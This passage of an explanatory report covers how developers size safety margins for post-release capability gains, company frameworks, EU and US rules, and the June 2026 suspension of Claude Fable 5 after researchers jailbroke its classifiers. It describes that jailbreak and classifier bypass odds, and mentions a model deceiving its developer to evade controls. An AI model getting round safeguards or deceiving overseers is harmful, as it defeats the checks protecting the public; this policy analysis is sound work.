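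For a model still in training, the sixfold buffer is large enough only if later gains are slow. The model could grow fourfold between tests, which would leave a factor of 1.5 for better scaffolds and other techniques. If those techniques improve threefold a year, three months of gains add a factor of 1.3, for a total of 5.3, just within the buffer. If they improve tenfold a year, three months add a factor of 1.8, and the total of 7.1 exceeds it. A released model that is no longer in training would have the whole buffer for later gains.

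In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the three-month interval with a six-month one. It would reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

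In December 2025, SaferAI graded the written policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Four of the criteria are the most relevant to capabilities gained after release.

| What SaferAI looked for | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches realistic attackers | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
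| Fixed intervals for repeat tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Allowance for enhancements after training | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Attention to changes outside the model, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | Ten at 10% or below |

Microsoft got only half marks for its allowance for later gains, although it promised to retest models at least every six months to assess progress in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic was the only company to set intervals in both time and compute, so Google DeepMind had evidently dropped its early pair by then.

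Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test its models every three months or when performance increased sixfold. The meaning of a sixfold increase is unclear on a test with a maximum score, since a model that solves 34% of the tasks cannot solve six times as many.

Meta received its 25% because its policy recognises that, as time passes, a lack of money may stop fewer people from misusing models. That is a good reason to have a margin, but not a way to work out its size. Meta also promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If other models could already enable that scenario, Meta's model might not meet the condition, however much people improved it.

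SaferAI graded what companies had promised, not whether the promises were well designed or whether companies kept them. It had also helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that came third. The grading covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because its main principle is flexibility and Anthropic can change it at any time. He considers the Risk Reports, which describe the overall risk every three to six months, one of the most important commitments.

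A Risk Report works somewhat like an expiry date, because each one gives Anthropic a chance to take account of new scaffolds and other gains. But the schedule alone does not show how much room the company leaves for gains between reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the reports and includes rules for outside review. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company from outside its board, has been able to request such reviews and approve the reviewers since April. Outside reviewers could ask Anthropic for the missing estimate of how much room it leaves.

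### Noam Brown's proposal

Effective compute measures what goes into training a model but leaves out the compute people later use to run it. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on reasoning models, addresses this gap in the abstract for his 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. He argues that single scores hide trends that matter for safety, and he proposes plotting performance against compute and updating companies' safety frameworks "to account for realistic high-compute use".

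Lecture slides from a Stanford course (2026), apparently also by Brown, call current safety evaluations "broken". They say these tests typically have a budget of less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on running a model. The $100 figure is consistent with what AISI spent on its hacking tests, if it refers to a single attempt. The slides recommend projecting test results to larger budgets.

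Projecting from $100 to $10 million would be a very long extrapolation, since it multiplies the budget by 100,000, or 16.6 doublings. At the 5.4 points per doubling of AISI's hypothetical model, that would add 90 points and take almost any model past almost any threshold. This result would reflect the assumption that scores keep rising at the same rate more than it would reflect the danger of the models.

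A developer could shorten the projection by running a few important tasks at $1,000 and $10,000 per attempt. It would still have to estimate the effect of a thousandfold increase, but the extra results might show whether the curve was levelling off. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend reporting how capability changes with the compute used to run the model, especially when the results matter for safety or policy.

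Brown's proposal deals mainly with outspending, where attackers use known methods on a larger budget. It helps less with later additions, because a new scaffold can improve performance at every budget. Goemans, Altman and colleagues likewise think forecasting is most promising for gains from extra computing time. They expect forecasting to be harder for scaffolds and harder still for restricted data, where it is difficult to establish even how much the data helps today.

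### Whether any margin can be justified

A sceptic could argue that every margin is a guess, because a developer can't size one properly without knowing either the most that anyone could get out of the model or how quickly people will improve it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues call the maximum "an increasingly elusive target" and think it is currently difficult to give forecasts a central role in safety decisions. A developer who knows neither will find it hard to defend a sixfold margin against someone who prefers twofold or sixtyfold.

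Goemans, Altman and colleagues suggest asking what an attacker with given resources could elicit from a model in a given time. A developer might claim, for example, that a criminal group with $100,000 could not use the model to break into a defended company network within six months. The margin for later gains then has to cover only that kind of attacker over those six months. They concede that developers may still not anticipate everything people will do with a model.

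The opposite objection is that later gains hardly change the risk, because the underlying model still limits what a scaffold can achieve. Impressive systems such as Big Sleep did use models at or near the frontier. Goemans, Altman and colleagues reply that more people can cause serious harm as cheaper and weaker models improve, even if the best possible performance stays the same. This is reasonable, but it supports a margin mainly for models already close to a threshold.

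The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases in general. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, he thinks they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. With margins, the worry would be that a company first decides to release a model and then finds a margin that allows it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a good safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, which engineers collect from the start of development until they retire the system. It uses the term "paper safety" for cases that merely approve a decision already made. It also objects to turning safety arguments into rigid standards, and that objection would apply to using the same sixfold margin for every model.

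Developers could make margins less arbitrary by testing their forecasts of later gains. At release, a developer would publish a forecast, such as a 90% chance that six months of outside improvements will help the model less than a sixfold increase in compute would. Six months later, it would apply the best new methods to the same weights and compare the result with the forecast. The 2024 template could include such forecasts, since Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim a probability instead of treating it as true or false. After doing this for several models, the developer would have some evidence for how large its next margin should be.

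This answers much of the sceptic's argument for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can restrict or withdraw the model if the forecast turns out too low. For an open-weight model, the margin has to cover every gain for as long as anyone uses a copy, and no company has a record of forecasting that far ahead.

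## What developers must do when a released model proves more capable

If a released model's capabilities exceed its safety margin, the developer has to notice, test the model again, tell the authorities, and restrict or withdraw it. Laws in Europe and the United States cover parts of this process. Most of their fixed deadlines start only after something has gone wrong, so a developer that learns its model can do more than the developer claimed may have no firm deadline.

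### Noticing and testing again

The most detailed rules are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter is for developers whose models pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act, which in practice means the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that do not adhere to the Code must show that they comply by other means and report their measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

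Developers that sign the Code agree to monitor their models after release and to run light tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points". A trigger point might be a date, an increase in inference compute (the computing power used to run the model), or a new affordance, such as access to a tool. Each developer chooses its own trigger points and must justify them. If the tests, the monitoring or an incident suggest that the risk has grown, the developer must investigate further and may have to repeat the full risk assessment.

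The light tests could easily miss a post-release gain, because the Code exempts them from Appendix 3, its standard for evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the appendix requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what potential misusers could do, for example by adjusting the scaffold, tools, fine-tuning and computing time. A developer could rerun an old test with the same scaffold, get the same score, and still meet the Code's standard for a light test. It would then have to rely on its monitoring to find out that users were getting much more from the model.

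A full reassessment must follow the stricter standard. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a developer must update its model report, which explains why it considers the risk acceptable, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. Examples include further training, additional tools, more inference compute, better evaluation methods and other developments that cast doubt on the earlier tests. A hobbyist's new scaffold could therefore require an update even if the developer had changed nothing.

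| Event | What a signatory has to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches a trigger point | Run a light test | Set by the developer |
| The developer plans a change that undermines its explanation | Reassess the risk and update the report | Before releasing the change |
| Someone else's discovery undermines the explanation | The same | A "reasonable" time |
| The developer confirms an updated report | Send it to the AI Office | Five business days |
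| The model remains among the developer's most capable on the market | Send the AI Office an updated report | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| The model causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure | Report the incident | Two days |
| The model causes a serious cybersecurity breach | Report the incident | Five days |

The third row matters most for an inability claim, and it has the vaguest deadline. The period of five business days starts only when the developer confirms the new report, and the work before that could take months. The six-monthly update limits the delay for a company's best models. Older models may not get one, although people can still improve them.

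Outside the EU, retesting a released model depends mostly on voluntary promises like those of Microsoft, Naver and Anthropic, and most of the companies SaferAI graded had no clear schedule for it. According to METR, company policies commonly include conditions for halting deployment, but a promise to halt the release of a new model does not commit a company to withdrawing one that people already use.

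xAI does mention models already in use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reports that the company may revoke accounts or temporarily shut systems down. But xAI also argues that a model's expected benefits may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies, so a bad result would not necessarily lead to a shutdown. The institute found no public safety framework at all for three other developers.

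A developer that retests a model also needs to know which parts of its safety case the result affects. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Carlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for this that borrows from work on self-driving cars. The developer attaches measurable indicators, each with a limit, to the claims in the case. When an indicator passes its limit, software flags the claims that depend on it, and people then revise the argument or restrict the model. The paper demonstrates the system on a cyber safety case template.

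In the invented example from the first section, the developer could use the model's score with the best public scaffold as one indicator and measure it every month. The developer would then see the jump to 58 solved tasks soon after the hobbyist published the new scaffold in month four. With an indicator based on the original scaffold, the developer would miss the jump and wrongly believe the safety case was up to date.

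### Telling the authorities

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Without waiting for harm to occur, it can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

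American state laws offer less protection against a newly found capability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All but one of the incidents it lists involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an outsider builds a scaffold that makes a released model much better at hacking, the law doesn't require anyone to report it unless one of the listed incidents follows.

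Other parts of SB 53 may still apply. Developers must publish a report when they release a substantially modified version of a model, though a scaffold built by an outsider is not a new version. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which should cover an honest claim on release day that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Repeating that claim after seeing good evidence that it was false would be harder to defend.

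SB 53 also gives some force to voluntary promises. A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. So a company that promises in its framework to retest every six months is legally required to do so in California. The company can remove the promise later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise little.

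New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles the California law but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a broader definition of an incident. A developer would write a safety case about national security before release, and any later event that weakened a claim in the safety case would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could then coordinate a response, investigate the cause and require better safeguards.

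Ortega bases this on industries that already report warning signs. In 2024, an American nuclear plant had to report that a secondary containment structure had stopped working for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown. Genetic engineering laboratories have to report an organism's escape from containment even if nobody comes close to falling ill.

The definition would cover a newly found capability, but it is hard to apply because Ortega does not say how much an event must weaken a claim to count. In the cyber template, one claim is that no better method would have raised the model's score. Almost every new scaffold on a public leaderboard weakens that claim a little, and an agency that received a report about each one would have trouble finding the serious cases. A developer could also avoid reporting by making fewer claims. To prevent this, Ortega suggests that the agency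 review each safety case before release and insist on some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

### Restricting or withdrawing the model

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out what a developer can do once it knows that a released model is dangerous, whether testers missed the danger or it arose when people improved the model after release. (Joe O'Brien, the lead author, is not the O'Brien of *Deep Ignorance*.) They sort the possible corrections into five groups, which the last column of the table applies to the kinds of post-release gain.

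| Correction | Examples | What it could limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some accounts, or allow only approved ones | All gains, for the people shut out |
| Limit how often people use it | Cap prompts per hour or the number of users | Repeated attempts and long agent runs |
| Restrict features | Shorten the context window, stop fine-tuning, filter outputs | Scaffolds that need a long memory, and gains from training |
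| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut off web browsing and other tools | Retrieval and tools |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market, or destroy it | All gains from the developer's own service |

In one of their invented cases, a model becomes more capable after release because the company raises the number of prompts users can send per hour. Agent programs that used to stop after a few minutes become practical, and people use them for cyberattacks and a political destabilisation campaign. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical uses. This can undo the gain without changing the model's weights because the agents need so many prompts.

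The work has four stages. To prepare, the company decides what will trigger a correction, who can order one, and what customers will use instead. It then monitors the model, makes a correction if needed, and afterwards repairs the model and investigates what went wrong. Some corrections may need to be automatic because software can do damage so quickly. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour.

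O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. They say the developer should test the repair extensively, ideally with outsiders, and may have to retire the model if no repair is good enough. They also note that training on human feedback, a common way to make models safer, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them.

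Filters and usage limits are safeguards, so a developer that adds them has to replace its inability argument with a control argument. A developer that has only tested for inability may not have the evidence for a control argument when it needs to act quickly.

### Open weights and commercial pressure

O'Brien and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their framework because nobody can enforce most of these restrictions on them. Every row of the table depends on controlling access, and the developer has no accounts to block once people run the model on their own computers. A European Commission recall order could not remove those copies either. This is a good reason to do the most demanding testing before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

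Cloud companies offer a partial substitute. Most large-scale use of AI models runs on their computers, so they could watch for dangerous uses, identify the customer and shut the model down. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power, such as new customers who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months. But this would miss someone who runs a model on privately owned chips to make a few hundred hacking attempts, which can be enough to succeed.

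A developer that does control access may still be reluctant to withdraw a model. Withdrawal breaks the products that customers have built on it. The developer loses revenue, may owe refunds, and may permanently lose customers to a less careful competitor. It may also doubt that withdrawal would help for long if open-weight models will soon be just as capable. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will therefore neglect to build the tools for withdrawal, or require far too much evidence before using them.

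Companies have withdrawn AI systems quickly before, but in cases where doing so was easier. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta took down Galactica, a science model, after three days because it produced false information. Few customers could have come to depend on either in that time. Capability gains after release tend to appear months later, when withdrawing a model is much harder because more customers may depend on it.

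Developers could reduce some of this pressure in advance by writing contracts that allow emergency restrictions and keeping an older model ready as a replacement. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that companies pool the losses from withdrawals, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. These measures would make it easier to act on weak evidence, which is usually all a developer has when it first hears of a new capability.

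### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Both share the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and outputs. Anthropic described the underlying model as exceptionally good at hacking, so it justified releasing Fable 5 by pointing to these safeguards rather than claiming the model was incapable of hacking.

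The US Commerce Department issued the order in a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented use of export controls. Anthropic needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use either model, including its own employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it announced the same day that it was suspending access for everyone.

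*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in the letter but cited laws on technology that could serve intelligence purposes. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the concern was military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The two accounts are consistent if the letter named a type of misuse without saying what made these models a threat.

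A fuller explanation came from outside the letter. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports the government's position that this jailbreak gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, in which the researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

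Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the comparison is specific enough for others to check. The comparison shows that what the researchers did with the bypass was not unusual. It is weaker evidence about how much someone could have done with the same bypass and more time, because one demonstration gives only a lower bound on what was possible.

The government was worried that the public could reach abilities that Anthropic had already described and tried to block. Neither side claimed that anyone had discovered a new ability in the underlying model, so the suspension is a poor example of an inability claim failing after release. But it shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model and how difficult it can be to bring one back.

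| Date in 2026 | What happened | Type of correction |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Approved users only, for Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspended both for everyone | Full removal from the market |
| 26 June | The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations | Approved users only |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls | None |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a new classifier | Output filtering |

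Anthropic could act within hours because it controlled access to the weights. But it could not limit the suspension to foreign nationals, the group the order covered. A system that verified users' identities might have let it keep serving Americans. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few businesses could have relied on it. The suspension is therefore weak evidence that withdrawing a model after a year of use would go as smoothly.

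It also doesn't show whether a company would withdraw a model voluntarily. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall, and that the same standard would essentially stop all new releases across the industry.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the remaining failures were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have up to a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and making 100 attempts might draw attention. The 99% figure applies only to this technique. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

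Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the suspension. If the center did hold that view of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the jailbreak required a worldwide withdrawal. Lutnick's announcement does not settle this. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing an evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the danger that controlled technology will reach the wrong people.

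After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In the draft, severity depends on how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic would begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity.

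These promises are voluntary and concern ways around safeguards. A new scaffold that made a model better at hacking without breaking any safeguard might not count. The first criterion could also become more lenient over time, because as existing tools improve, a jailbreak adds less beyond them.

The government's procedure was also improvised. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the June order as part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". The Harvard Law Review points out that it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law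 and based on technical facts.
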